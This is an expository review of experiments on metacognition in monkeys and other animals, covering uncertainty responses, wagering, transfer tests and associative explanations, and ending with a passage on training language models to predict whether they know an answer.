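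A monkey that bets badly may still be monitoring its uncertainty. Beran and Friedlein say that, in their experience, good wagers are much harder to elicit from monkeys than other metacognitive responses. They conclude that their monkeys had a metacognitive limitation "at least in this type of task", and want other kinds of wager tried before anyone generalises. The same monkeys might do better if they could decline a hard test. Species may also matter. Beran and Friedlein found no difference between capuchins and macaques, but in earlier experiments by the same laboratory, capuchins were much more reluctant than macaques to opt out, and did so only when their chance of success was very low. According to Subias and colleagues, most laboratory research on metacognition in monkeys has used rhesus macaques, so there is less evidence about other monkeys.

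Nakamura, Watanabe, Betsuyaku and Fujita (2011) extended this kind of betting to pigeons and bantams (small chickens), which made a perceptual decision and then bet on it. The simplest transfer test for these birds is to change the stimuli and keep the task. A bird that still bet well would show that it had not just memorised which stimuli called for a low bet. But this would be a smaller step than the macaques' move from perception to memory, because the difficulty of each trial would still be visible on the display, and the bird could still be relying on how long it took to answer.

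## Transfer without trial-by-trial feedback, and the associative explanation

A bird could pass a transfer test by betting low after slow answers, simply because it had learned that slow answers often go unrewarded. Psychologists call such explanations associative because they rely only on learned links between cues, responses and rewards.

Two experiments published in 2010 made associative explanations harder to defend. In one, monkeys got no feedback until the end of a block of trials. In the other, they faced four tasks in random order.

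### Cues that survive a change of task

Wavering, when an animal moves towards one answer and then turns back, is a cue that can accompany almost any difficult choice. Sayers, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *The misbehaviour of a metacognitive monkey*, describe a monkey that made its uncertainty responses after long delays and a lot of wavering, even when they controlled for trial difficulty. An observer could therefore have predicted some of these responses from the monkey's movements. The monkey could also have used its own wavering as a cue, though this doesn't show that it did.

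Wavering is hard to classify as public or private. As *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out, an observer can see the movement, but the animal also feels it through proprioception, the sense of body position. The paper adds that such behaviour contributes to people's reports of their own confidence. A monkey that declined because it felt itself wavering might therefore be doing something people also do.

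Response time is a related cue, but an animal can be slow without wavering. Jozefowiez and colleagues note that animals learn about time intervals in nearly all experiments with food rewards, so a monkey could plausibly learn how long its successful choices usually take.

The competition between responses that Crystal and Foote describe also persists when the task changes. Subias and colleagues suggest testing this by offering a better reward for the right answer, which should make answering more attractive and the alternative less common. Better rewards did not have this effect in experiments where apes and macaques could look inside tubes for food before choosing one. But those animals were looking for information rather than declining to answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about declining.

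The recent rate of reward could matter too. A monkey that has just had several timeouts might decline the next trial whatever is on the screen. If hard trials come in runs, or its attention drifts for minutes at a time, it will decline more often when it is less accurate, in any task. Novelty is another possible cue, as with the new pairs of objects in Washburn and colleagues' experiment.

### A learner that notices only its own slowness

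A hypothetical example shows how easily such a cue could produce transfer. Suppose a learner does a task with an opt-out, where a right answer earns two pellets, a wrong answer earns nothing, and declining always earns one. The learner is right on 90% of the trials it answers within a second and on 40% of those that take longer. Quick answers therefore earn 1.8 pellets on average and slow ones 0.8, so it learns to decline whenever a second passes without an answer.

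The experimenter now adds the opt-out to a different task, which has 100 easy and 100 hard trials. The table shows how the learner would do if it had to answer every trial.

| Difficulty | Quick answers | Right among quick | Slow answers | Right among slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 76 | 20 | 10 |
| Hard | 40 | 30 | 60 | 21 |

When the learner can opt out, it declines 20 easy trials and 60 hard ones. It gets 106 of the other 120 right, or 88%, compared with 68.5% on forced tests. On hard trials, it scores 75% when it chooses to answer and 51% when it cannot decline. An animal that reacted only to the display would not show this improvement within one level of difficulty.

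It also meets all three standards of immediacy, because it has nothing to learn in the new task. Faster transfer is therefore not evidence against this explanation.

More refined measures of confidence have the same limitation. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, four macaques showed their confidence by wagering time in a perception task and a memory task. All four had meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratios above zero in both tasks, but a monkey that relied on its response times could also score above zero.

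### A model that compares payoffs

Jozefowiez and colleagues proposed a model that can explain declining without reference to hesitation. Its two main assumptions are that an animal chooses the response with the highest expected payoff and that the animal's perception is noisy. They applied the model to an experiment in which rats judged whether a stimulus had lasted less or more than four seconds. A right answer earned the full reward, a wrong one earned nothing, and the uncertain response always earned half.

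If "short" is the right answer with probability *p*, given what a rat has perceived, choosing "short" is worth *p* rewards on average and choosing "long" is worth 1 − *p*. One of these is always at least a half, so a rat that maximised its food would never need to decline. Jozefowiez and colleagues therefore added risk aversion by assuming that an amount of food *A* has a subjective value of *A*<sup>c</sup>, with *c* below 1. The rat should then decline when the chance that its better answer is right falls below (1/2)<sup>c</sup>. The rats' behaviour was best fitted by a *c* of 0.46, which gives a threshold of about 73%. The chance of being right is most likely to fall below this threshold for durations close to four seconds.

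The model meets both of the usual criteria for metacognition. It declines more often as difficulty increases, and it is more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. But it fits the rats' behavior imperfectly. Declining improves the model's accuracy at every duration, while it improved the rats' accuracy only at the most difficult ones. The model also declines tests at the easiest durations less often than the rats did.

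In the model proposed by Jozefowiez and colleagues, the animal learns only how much food each response earns for each perceived duration. It can therefore decline when its chance of success is low without having to represent that it might be wrong. One could argue that declining in this way is already a form of uncertainty monitoring, but Jozefowiez and colleagues would disagree. Better data on declining would not resolve this, because the disagreement is about what counts as metacognition.

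The model can also explain some transfer. While a monkey practises a new task without the opt-out, it learns how much food each answer usually brings. It already knows from the old task what the opt-out is worth, so it can compare the two as soon as the symbol appears. Jozefowiez and colleagues say this works when both tasks use the same stimulus dimension, such as duration. When the dimensions differ, whether it works depends on how far the animal generalises between them.

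The model explains memory results less easily. It treats forgetting as growing noise in the remembered stimulus, and at first it wrongly predicted that monkeys would decline more often as the delay increased, and then less often. Hampton's monkeys had declined more often as the delay got longer. Jozefowiez and colleagues corrected the prediction by letting the model learn separate payoffs for different delays. Delay length is a public cue, so a monkey could use it to decline more often after long delays without consulting its memory.

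They accept that the model may not explain Kornell and colleagues' result, in which monkeys transferred their betting from perceptual tasks to a memory task, because stimulus generalisation is implausible there. But they argue that the model's failure would not prove metacognition, since another simple model might succeed. They want researchers to build a model of metacognition and show that it fits the data better. That is a reasonable aim, but if nothing else counts as proof, no transfer experiment could prove metacognition on its own. Experiments can still show which simple explanations are wrong. Crystal and a colleague had planned transfer tests with rats, but such models later made Crystal doubt the tests' prospects.

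Researchers also disagree about whether to reward the uncertain response. Smith and colleagues proposed in 2008 that experimenters should not reward it directly. Jozefowiez and colleagues reply that even an animal with genuine metacognition would need a reason to choose that response. If a right answer wins $100 and a wrong answer or declining wins nothing, a person who knows she is guessing should still guess. But this example leaves out penalties. If a wrong answer brings a long timeout, an animal can benefit from declining even if it gets no food for it.

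### Feedback at the end of a block

*The comparative study of metacognition* presented a similar model in 2008. In that model, an answer becomes less attractive the further a stimulus is from those for which that answer earned food, while the uncertain response is equally attractive for all stimuli. The paper also showed that a simple aversion to stimuli that cause errors could make accuracy higher on chosen tests than on forced ones. The same four researchers then designed an experiment to weaken the case for such explanations.

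Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond Stimulus Cues and Reinforcement Signals*, gave humans and monkeys a series of qualitatively different tasks with an uncertain response. Changing the task removed many of the cues subjects could have learned earlier. Subjects also received feedback only after completing a block of trials, and in a rearranged order.

Suppose a monkey judges whether displays are sparse or dense in a block of four trials, and gets two clear displays right and two ambiguous ones wrong. With ordinary feedback, a timeout follows each ambiguous display, so the monkey can learn to avoid them. If the experimenter defers feedback, the next display follows in place of the timeout, and the monkey gets two rewards and two timeouts only at the end of the block.

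Deferring feedback may not be enough, because a monkey that remembered the order of the trials could still match outcomes to them if the outcomes came in the same order. If all the rewards come first and the timeouts follow, their order doesn't show which displays led to errors. For four trials with two rewards and two timeouts, there are six possible matchings, and the feedback doesn't show which is correct.

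Under these conditions, the humans and the monkeys still declined the most difficult trials. Couchman and colleagues concluded that the monkeys' uncertainty responses could reflect high-level monitoring of their decisions, though not necessarily full self-awareness. They also thought that separating performance from reinforcement raised questions about whether reinforcement is the critical force in animal learning.

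The result is good evidence against the idea that monkeys must be punished on particular stimuli before they decline them. But summary feedback still gives some information about which stimuli are difficult. Suppose each block has four trials, each equally likely to be easy or hard, and a monkey gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Blocks that contain a given easy trial average 75% right, and blocks that contain a given hard trial average 65%. That is a difference of 10 percentage points, compared with 40 under trial-by-trial feedback.

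A learner could still detect this difference, but it would need roughly four to five times as many trials, and even more if the blocks were longer. Blocked feedback therefore makes learning about the new stimuli much slower but not impossible, so the first few blocks provide the cleanest evidence of transfer.

Deferring feedback in a new task also doesn't erase what a monkey learned in earlier ones. A monkey that already associates its own slowness or wavering with failure can use that association without further rewards. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against new learning about stimuli than against earlier learning about the monkey's own behaviour.

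### Learning from easier trials

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argued that a simple reinforcement-learning model could account for the key findings of Couchman and colleagues and several others that researchers had used against associative models. He described Couchman and colleagues' finding more narrowly than they did, as showing that monkeys would avoid the most difficult trials even if they had experienced those trials only under deferred feedback. That leaves open what the monkeys might have learned from easier trials.

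A simplified example, not Le Pelley's own model, shows why this matters. Suppose a monkey classifies displays from level 1, the sparsest, to level 9, the densest, and has had ordinary feedback only at those two levels. The "sparse" answer has an attraction of 1 at level 1 and loses a fifth of its attraction with each step away from it. The "dense" answer follows the same pattern from level 9. The uncertain response has a constant attraction of 0.5.

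At level 4, the "sparse" answer has an attraction of about 0.51, so the monkey chooses it. At level 5, both answers have an attraction of about 0.41, so it declines. By symmetry, it answers "dense" at level 6. The monkey has never received feedback on the most ambiguous display, but it declines only that one because it generalises from what it has learned about the value of the easy displays.

For this explanation to work across tasks, the attraction of the uncertain response has to fall between the attractions of the easy and hard choices in each task. If it were fixed at 0.5, the monkey would decline every trial in a task whose displays all had attractions below 0.5, and no trials in a task whose displays all had attractions above 0.5. Selective declining in both kinds of task would be hard to explain with one fixed attraction.

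Basile and Hampton (2014), in *Metacognition as discrimination*, agree with many criticisms of the associative models but doubt that the alternative from Smith and colleagues helps to specify how metacognition works. They propose treating metacognition as a discrimination problem, by trying to find out what the animal discriminates when it makes a metacognitive response. On this approach, a response to hesitation and a response to a weak memory would be different findings, whether or not both count as metacognition.

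### Four tasks in random order

Smith and colleagues mixed four tasks at random, so the task could change from one trial to the next. The macaques could use an uncertainty response in every task, and four of the five used it adaptively. This suggests that the skill is not limited to one exceptional monkey, but five animals are too few to estimate how common it is. If they were a random sample of macaques, the result would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

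Mixing the tasks makes several simple strategies less useful. A monkey cannot spend a whole session avoiding one range of stimuli, because the relevant range changes with the task. It also cannot predict much about the next trial from its recent rate of reward, since an easy trial from another task might follow a run of errors. And if the uncertain response is always equally attractive, that level of attraction has to suit all four tasks.

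But even with random ordering, a monkey could learn four separate habits. If each display identifies its task, the monkey could learn which displays to avoid in each one. Two of the macaques also had earlier experience with an uncertainty response in one of the four tasks, a choice between dense and sparse displays. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that monkeys can use the response across several tasks than that they can transfer it to an unfamiliar one.

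Deferring feedback makes it harder to learn four habits, and random ordering makes it harder to follow one strategy for a whole block. Subias and colleagues recommend making animals switch tasks within a session to test whether they have a flexible strategy. Combining this with deferred feedback on unfamiliar tasks would be a stricter test than either method alone.

Hampton (2019) reports that a competing mental task impairs monkeys' metacognitive performance. This gives some further support to Smith and colleagues, because one might expect the extra task to matter less if monkeys declined through a simple habit. However, using hesitation as a cue might also require attention, so this result does not show which cue the monkeys use.

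### Which designs remove which cues

Comparing metacognition with a single "associative explanation" can hide differences between these cues. In *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2014) considered several mechanisms that might explain how monkeys perform on memory-monitoring tests. Subias and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that macaques can express confidence accurately even when the confidence response does not compete with answering.

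To show what each transfer design achieves, the table lists the most useful control for each cue and the main possibility that control leaves open.

| Cue | Control | What could still guide the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Past rewards for particular stimuli | New task with deferred, rearranged feedback | Generalisation from easier stimuli |
| Competition between responses | Separate screens for answering and betting | Hesitation during the answer |
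| Time taken to answer | Bet before the test | Time taken to choose the bet |
| Recent rate of reward | Random order and deferred feedback | Changes in alertness |
| Novelty | Equally familiar stimuli on easy and hard trials | Low expectation of reward |
| Wavering | Comparison of trials with equal wavering | Hesitation without visible movement |

Several of these controls address only part of the problem. If a monkey's alertness falls for a few minutes, it may make more errors and also decline more trials, so it will decline more often when it is less accurate, even among trials of equal difficulty. Such a lapse can't explain why the monkey declines more hard trials than easy ones when they come in random order, but it could explain why the monkey does better on the hard trials it chooses than on those it is forced to take.

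A monkey that bets before the test may still hesitate over the bet, and how long it hesitates may depend on how easily it processed the picture it has to remember. Moving the bet before the test therefore changes which behavioural cues are available but does not remove them all.

The transfer experiments by Washburn, Kornell, Morgan, Couchman and their colleagues all leave two cues in place. These are the animal's hesitation, including any wavering it can feel, and its general alertness, which can affect both its accuracy and its willingness to answer. Random ordering in Smith and colleagues' experiment does not remove these cues either.

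An experimenter could test the role of hesitation by recording the monkey's movements and response times in a new task, then comparing trials with equal difficulty, delay and wavering. If the monkey still declined more of the trials it was likely to fail, its visible hesitation could not explain the difference. The experimenter would need a separate measure to estimate which trials those were, because the monkey does not show what it would have answered on trials it declines.

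## Six experiments in which transfer first failed and later succeeded

Washburn, Kornell and their colleagues reported that monkeys used an uncertainty response appropriately as soon as the task changed, but Brown's monkeys, as a group, did not. Brown trained them to decline difficult size discriminations and then added the same thumbs-down symbol to five more tests in turn: brightness, arc length, rotation, memory, and memory with the choice made in advance. Declining had no significant overall relation to difficulty in the brightness and arc-length tests, but it did in the rotation test and both memory tests. Brown, Templer and Hampton (2016) published a series of generalisation tests of this kind in *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys*. The figures below come from Brown's thesis.

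### Training on circle size

Brown started with 12 male rhesus monkeys with a year's experience of computer tests. The target circle was 100 pixels across, and the distracters differed from it by 24, 18, 12, 6 or 0 pixels in either direction. To pass the training, a monkey had to complete at least 20 sessions with the opt-out and decline the hardest trials at least 30 percentage points more often than the easiest ones, averaged over five sessions. Eight monkeys passed. The other four never learned to use the opt-out well, and Brown dropped them from the later experiments.

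The eight monkeys' final training session showed a strong link between declining and difficulty, but Brown had selected them for that link, so the accuracy results are more informative. Each level of difficulty had 24 trials with the opt-out and 12 forced tests. Overall, the monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on forced tests (*p* < .05). The advantage disappeared when Brown compared trials of equal difficulty (*p* = .79). The monkeys had been more accurate because they took fewer hard trials, and there was no sign in their choices that they knew which of two equally hard trials they would get right.

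Brown suggests that the monkeys had little to know about their chances beyond the visible difficulty. The difficulty of a size discrimination depends on the display, so a monkey's chance of success may hardly vary among trials at the same level. At the hardest level, the target was identical to the distracters, so no insight could have raised accuracy above 25%. At the easiest level, the monkeys made few avoidable errors. Only the three middle levels left much room for a difference in accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence against self-monitoring, but the size task also provides no evidence that the monkeys used anything beyond the visible difficulty.

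### The first new task

In the brightness task, the monkeys had to find a grey square among three lighter or darker ones. After the usual training without the opt-out, Brown alternated brightness sessions with size sessions that included the opt-out, at least five of each, to check that the monkeys were still declining the appropriate trials in the size task.

In the first session with the thumbs-down beside the squares, the monkeys declined about 69% of the trials they could decline, up from 40% in the size task. Two of the eight monkeys declined every one. Since all eight had the same number of chances to decline, the other six must have averaged about 59%, so those two account for only part of the increase.

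Across all eight monkeys, the rate of declining did not vary significantly with difficulty (*p* = .08). Five of the eight declined more of the hardest trials than of the easiest, and Brown thinks several of them transferred robustly. When she left out the two monkeys that declined every trial, the relation became significant (*p* < .05). Leaving animals out after seeing the results makes an analysis less trustworthy, but those two monkeys could not show which trials they would rather avoid.

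The monkeys probably earned fewer pellets by declining every test, since a monkey that is right on 85% of the easiest trials earns an average of 1.7 pellets by taking the test and one by declining. Brown considers several reasons for this behaviour. The monkeys may have preferred a steady, slightly smaller income, or not known how to use the symbol here and settled on one response. They may also have felt generally unsure in an unfamiliar situation, in which case constant declining would itself be a reaction to uncertainty. No monkey took every test. Brown concludes that the pattern is not strong evidence for or against private cues.

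### Results across the five transfers

Seven monkeys went on to the arc-length task, in which they had to find an arc of a certain length. Brown had removed one of the two monkeys that declined everything, because that monkey took too long to complete his trials. The rotation task used circles filled with dots, and the distracters were rotated up to 50 degrees from the target.

In the memory test, a monkey saw and touched one picture, waited between 0.2 and 48 seconds, and then had to find it among four. The same four pictures appeared on every trial, so their appearance did not indicate how hard a trial was. Difficulty depended on the delay. At first, the opt-out appeared with the four pictures. In the last experiment, with six monkeys, it appeared after the delay but before the pictures, so the monkeys had to decide whether to opt out before seeing the test.

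The table shows the final training session for the size task and the first session with the opt-out for the other tasks. The two "share" columns give partial eta squared, the share of a measure's variation that is associated with difficulty after removing stable differences between monkeys. With *n* monkeys, it equals *F*/(*F* + *n* − 1), where *F* is the test statistic Brown reports.

| Task | Monkeys | Declining by difficulty, *p* | Share for declining | Share for accuracy | Chosen against forced accuracy, *p* |
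|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (training) | 8 | < .01 | 0.72 | 0.90 | < .05 |
| Brightness | 8 | .08 | 0.32 | 0.88 | .09 |
| Arc length | 7 | .06 | 0.43 | 0.83 | .22 |
| Rotation | 7 | < .05 | 0.50 | 0.80 | < .05 |
| Memory, choice during test | 7 | < .01 | 0.80 | 0.34 | .06 |
| Memory, choice before test | 6 | < .01 | 0.57 | 0.57 | .12 |

The shares suggest that transfer improved more gradually, although the *p*-values make it look as if it began with the rotation task. Without the two monkeys that declined everything, the share for brightness rises from 0.32 to 0.42, about the same as for arc length. In a direct comparison of the hardest and easiest trials, the monkeys already succeeded with arc length (*p* < .05) but narrowly missed significance in the last memory test (*p* = .06).

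Rotation was the only new task in which the monkeys were significantly more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. They were also more accurate on chosen tests in both memory experiments, but with so few monkeys the differences could have been due to chance. That advantage would have been better evidence of a private cue if it held at equal delays, but Brown reports no separate test of this.

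In the perceptual tasks, difficulty was much more closely related to accuracy than to declining. In the first memory session, with the pictures in view, the monkeys' declining was closely related to the delay (0.80), but their accuracy was only loosely related to it (0.34). Their memories may have felt weaker after a long delay but still been good enough to pick one picture out of four. The monkeys may also have been reacting to the delay itself, a public cue.

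### What the monkeys had already learned

Brown doubts that the monkeys relied on the delay, since none of the perceptual tasks had one. But the monkeys had done at least 20 sessions of the memory test before she added the opt-out, with food for right answers and timeouts for wrong ones. They could have learned in those sessions that tests after long delays earned less food and, as in Jozefowiez and colleagues' model, declined those tests as soon as they could opt out. They could have learned which perceptual trials to decline in the same way, since they had also practised those tasks for food.

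The monkeys in the last experiment could also have been responding to the length of the delay. Before the experiment, they had to practise the memory test with the opt-out until they declined the longest delays at least 30 percentage points more often than the shortest. The experiment then used the same pictures and delays, and changed only the timing of the choice to take or decline the test, which now came before the four pictures appeared. The monkeys could no longer react to those pictures or to their own hesitation between answers, but they could still decline after long delays, as they had learned to do during practice.

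Some of the monkeys may also have declined memory tests long before Brown's experiments. Six of the original 12 had taken part in a metacognition task with hidden food (Templer and Hampton, 2012). Brown's group-level results don't separate these monkeys from the others, so they don't show whether monkeys without that experience transferred as well.

In each perceptual task, a monkey could also have learned to avoid the hardest displays during its first session with the opt-out, even if it transferred nothing. That session included 12 forced tests at the hardest level, where a monkey can only guess. It would get about nine of these wrong, and each error brought a timeout. Brown analysed each first session as a whole, but comparing the opening and closing trials would have shown whether the monkeys declined the right trials from the start or only later.

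Brown also adjusted how many times some monkeys had to touch the screen to collect the guaranteed pellet after declining a trial. She did this from the rotation task on for one monkey, because he had declined every arc-length trial. If he declined more than 70% of the trials in a session, the number of touches doubled for the next, and if he declined fewer than 30%, it halved. When another monkey declined every rotation trial, she did the same for him in the memory tests. This was a sensible way to keep the animals from declining everything, but it also made a relation between declining and difficulty easier to detect, so it may explain part of the improvement.

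### Why transfer improved

Brown offers three explanations for the improvement. The monkeys may have become better at using the opt-out with practice. The symbol's meaning may have changed for them as they used it in different tasks. Or the surprise of seeing it in a new place may have worn off.

Surprise fits well with how many trials the monkeys declined in the first transfer session. It also fits the number of monkeys that declined every trial, which fell from two with brightness to one each with arc length and rotation, and none in the memory tests. However, Brown had made declining less favorable for two monkeys by the time of the memory tests. Surprise also explains only why the monkeys declined too often, not how they chose which trials to decline once it had worn off.

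The idea of a changed meaning explains more. Brown supposes that the monkeys first attended to whatever was most noticeable in the size task, such as the similarity of the circles. As the tasks changed, that cue stopped being useful, while a feeling of uncertainty continued to predict failure. The monkeys would gradually have come to rely on that feeling, which was common to all the tasks. This would explain the weak early transfer and the later success with memory. It would also make varied training more useful than the same amount of training in one task, a possibility that matters for language models too.

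But the monkeys probably also hesitate over hard choices in all of these tasks, so Brown moved the choice before the test in the last experiment. The gradual improvement suggests that the monkeys came to rely on something general, but it doesn't show that it was private.

The effect of practice is harder to assess. Brown says her data can't test it, because the monkeys' training differed in small ways and they may not have found the tasks equally difficult. She also gave every monkey the tasks in the same order. If the right use of the opt-out is easy to discover in the rotation task, the monkeys might have done as well on it had it come first.

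An experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities with two groups of monkeys. One group would practise the opt-out for 60 sessions in a size task, and the other for 20 sessions each in size, brightness and arc-length tasks. The experimenter would then offer both groups the opt-out in the rotation task. If transfer depends on the amount of practice, the groups should do about equally well. If it depends on the symbol losing its connection with particular displays, the group with varied training should do better.

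### Making memories weaker and stronger

Templer (2009), in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, instead kept the task the same and varied how much the monkeys were likely to remember. Her thesis came from the same laboratory as Brown's and describes a hidden-food task like the one she and Hampton published in 2012.

An experimenter hid two raisins under one of four cups while a monkey watched. A barrier then blocked the monkey's view for a set delay before it could reach for a cup. On two-thirds of trials, the monkey could instead slide aside a green panel and take the single raisin underneath. As with Brown's pellets, a monkey that had forgotten the location did better to decline the test. Templer adjusted the delay for each of her six monkeys so that they got roughly 40% to 70% of the tests right.

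In the first experiment, the monkeys were right on 80% of the tests they chose and 61% of forced ones. Their advantage on chosen tests was significant in the first session that included both kinds. But they were better at finding raisins in the two nearer cups, and they declined more often when the raisins were in the farther ones. When Templer analysed the near and far cups separately, the advantage was no longer significant. As with Brown's circles, the monkeys could have improved their results by avoiding trials that were visibly harder.

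Templer therefore added trials in which the experimenter hid no raisins under the cups. The barrier stayed up, the usual delay passed, and the monkey had to choose a cup or decline. The monkeys declined 96% of these trials, compared with 31% of normal ones, and the difference was already significant in the first session. Three monkeys took only one of their 30 trials each, and two others took none, so those two could not have learned from failure on such trials. This is stronger evidence of immediate transfer than any first session in Brown's experiments, where every monkey received feedback on forced tests.

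In another experiment, Templer mixed in delays of 3 and 96 seconds. The monkeys declined fewer than 1% of tests after the short delay and 91% after the long one. On forced tests, their accuracy was 92% after the short delay and 29%, close to guessing, after the long one.

Templer also compared chosen and forced tests after a 96-second delay, and found that two of the six monkeys were significantly more accurate on the chosen ones. However, one of the two had chosen only a single test at that delay. The statistic she reports implies that he got it right, along with four of his 40 forced tests. If his five right answers had fallen at random among all 41 tests, the chosen test would have had a 12% chance of being one of them. So there is good evidence that only one monkey chose the tests he was likely to pass when the delay was the same.

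So far, all the new trials that weakened memory had also been unusual, and the monkeys might have been declining anything unusual. To test this, the experimenter lifted the baited cup a second time on some trials, to remind the monkey where the raisins were. Templer also lengthened the ordinary delays, to leave room for improvement. If the monkeys were declining trials because they were unusual, they should have declined the trials with a second look more often. Instead, they declined 33% of them, compared with 56% of trials with a single look. All six monkeys declined less often after a second look, though the effect was clear in only four.

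Together, these experiments make it unlikely that the monkeys were avoiding far cups or strange events. They don't rule out that the monkeys relied on public cues, since an observer could have predicted a monkey's success from whether the experimenter hid any raisins, how long the monkey waited, and whether it got a second look. A second look might also have made the baited cup more attractive relative to the panel.

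The two sets of experiments test different kinds of generality. Templer's monkeys coped with the new trials at once, but the cups, the panel and the judgment stayed the same, so her results are more informative about what controls declining within one task. Brown changed the judgment itself, which makes her experiments better evidence of how far the response can spread and how much experience that takes. Hampton, who worked on both, cites them in a later review, *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (2019), and concludes only that monkeys can generalise such skills "at least weakly" to other domains.

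### Deciding before or during the test

Brown's monkeys did somewhat less well when they had to decide before seeing the memory test. She suggests two reasons. In every earlier task they had practised deciding with the test in view, and seeing the pictures may have helped by making one of the answers seem familiar.

Hampton reports a similar pattern in other experiments, in which monkeys' choices improved their accuracy more when the memory test was visible as they chose. He argues that during the delay, a monkey may have little to base its choice on except whether it has a memory at all, but that once the test appears, it can also judge how difficult that test is.

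Someone who sees an exam question before deciding whether to attempt it has the same advantage. But the extra information includes public cues, such as how similar the possible answers are, so better choices during a test do not necessarily show better introspection. Choices before a test give clearer evidence of introspection but may underestimate what an animal can do. Subias and colleagues note that most studies have offered the choice at the same time as the test.

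### Whether scores rise and fall together

Researchers can also test whether metacognition is general by measuring how well each subject's confidence follows its accuracy in two tasks, then checking whether subjects who judge themselves well in one task also do so in the other. This test of covariation needs no unfamiliar task, unlike a transfer experiment, which tests whether a response learned in one setting works in another.

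Yudian Cai and colleagues used covariation in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*. Four macaques judged the resolution of images in a perceptual task and did a separate test of memory for time. They wagered time on each answer by keeping a hand on the screen, which they had to do for an unpredictable period to qualify for a reward.

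The monkeys' metacognitive efficiency (meta-*d*′/*d*′) in perception did not correlate with their efficiency in memory across 20 days of testing, although another index suggested some generality. Cai and colleagues conclude that macaque metacognition is "highly domain-specific", meaning that monitoring perception and monitoring memory are largely separate abilities.

This finding is compatible with Brown's results, although the two seem to conflict. A monkey might use the same cue in both tasks even if the cue was more reliable in one. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, for example, quick answers were more often right in both tasks, but the correlation was about twice as strong in memory (−0.18) as in perception (−0.08). A monkey that relied on its speed could transfer its wagers successfully even if its scores in the two tasks varied independently.

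Scores on two tasks can also rise and fall together without transfer. If a monkey is tired on Monday and alert on Tuesday, it may judge its own answers more accurately on Tuesday in both tasks, even if it learned to wager in each task separately and would fail in a third.

Measurement error makes the absence of a correlation hard to interpret. If 80% of the daily variation in each score is noise, the scores for two perfectly correlated abilities will have an average correlation of only 0.2. With 20 days of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

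Noise seems to have been a problem here. Cai and colleagues shuffled each monkey's confidence levels among its answers many times, to see what scores a monkey without metacognition would get. The monkeys' real efficiency was higher than at least 94% of the shuffled scores in perception, but higher than only 79% to 86% of them in memory. One monkey could plausibly score that high in memory by chance, though it is unlikely that all four would. The monkeys' efficiency was also no better in the last ten days than in the first ten, which rules out steady improvement but not smaller daily changes. If their ability hardly varied from day to day, a correlation across days would be hard to find.

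Studies of people usually compare individuals instead of days. Four monkeys are too few for this, because a correlation between four individuals would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant. Cai and colleagues' summary of the human research cites some studies in which people with efficient metacognition in one task tend to have it in another. But they see growing evidence from brain anatomy, brain activity and patients with brain damage that people have specialised abilities for different domains. People can still use one confidence scale for many kinds of question, so specialised abilities do not prevent a response from transferring.

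The wagers also help show whether the monkeys relied on hesitation. If they had judged their confidence by their response times, they should have waited longer after quick answers. Cai and colleagues found no correlation between response time and waiting time in the comparison of the two tasks, even though quick answers were more often right. This is direct evidence that macaques' confidence can follow their accuracy without depending on how quickly they answered.

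Two of the monkeys also did the perceptual task while the researchers applied a magnetic pulse to part of the prefrontal cortex. When the pulse came during the judgment, the monkeys answered as accurately as before, but their waiting times differed less between right and wrong answers. They also began to wait longer after quick answers (a correlation of −0.195). Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have turned to response time when the pulse disrupted their usual way of judging confidence. If so, a macaque can use either kind of cue, and we can't tell from its success in one task which cue it will use in the next.

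## Training a language model to predict whether it knows the answer

Researchers can ask two language models the same thousands of questions and use one as an outside observer of the other. This lets them check for public cues more directly than they could with macaques.

Much of this work starts from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". Their largest model had 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Current models are far more capable, so the design of the experiment now matters more than the exact scores.

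### Training the predictor

Kadavath and colleagues first measured how often a model answered each question correctly. They had it answer each question 30 times, with enough randomness that its answers could differ, and scored each answer. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set.

They then added a new output to the model and trained the whole model, including this output, to predict the labels. For the question above, the training penalty (cross-entropy) is −20 log *p* − 10 log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of "I know". The penalty is lowest when *p* is 2/3, the share of right answers. The model makes this prediction at the end of the question, before producing any answer. The closest animal counterpart is the bet that Morgan and colleagues' monkeys placed before a memory test.

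P(IK) measures the chance of answering correctly, which isn't always the same as knowing the answer. Owain Evans pointed out to the researchers that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick a number at random and be right about three-quarters of the time.

### From trivia to arithmetic, stories and code

For the main transfer test, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers. They then tested it on arithmetic, LAMBADA (story passages with a missing word), writing Python functions, and GSM8K (school maths word problems). Most prompts included ten solved examples from the new task, which showed the model what the task was like but not which problems it would get wrong.

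The researchers trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, stories and Python together. GSM8K was new to both versions. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so it reflects both sensitivity and calibration. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

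| Task | AUC, trivia training | AUC, four-task training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story passages | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

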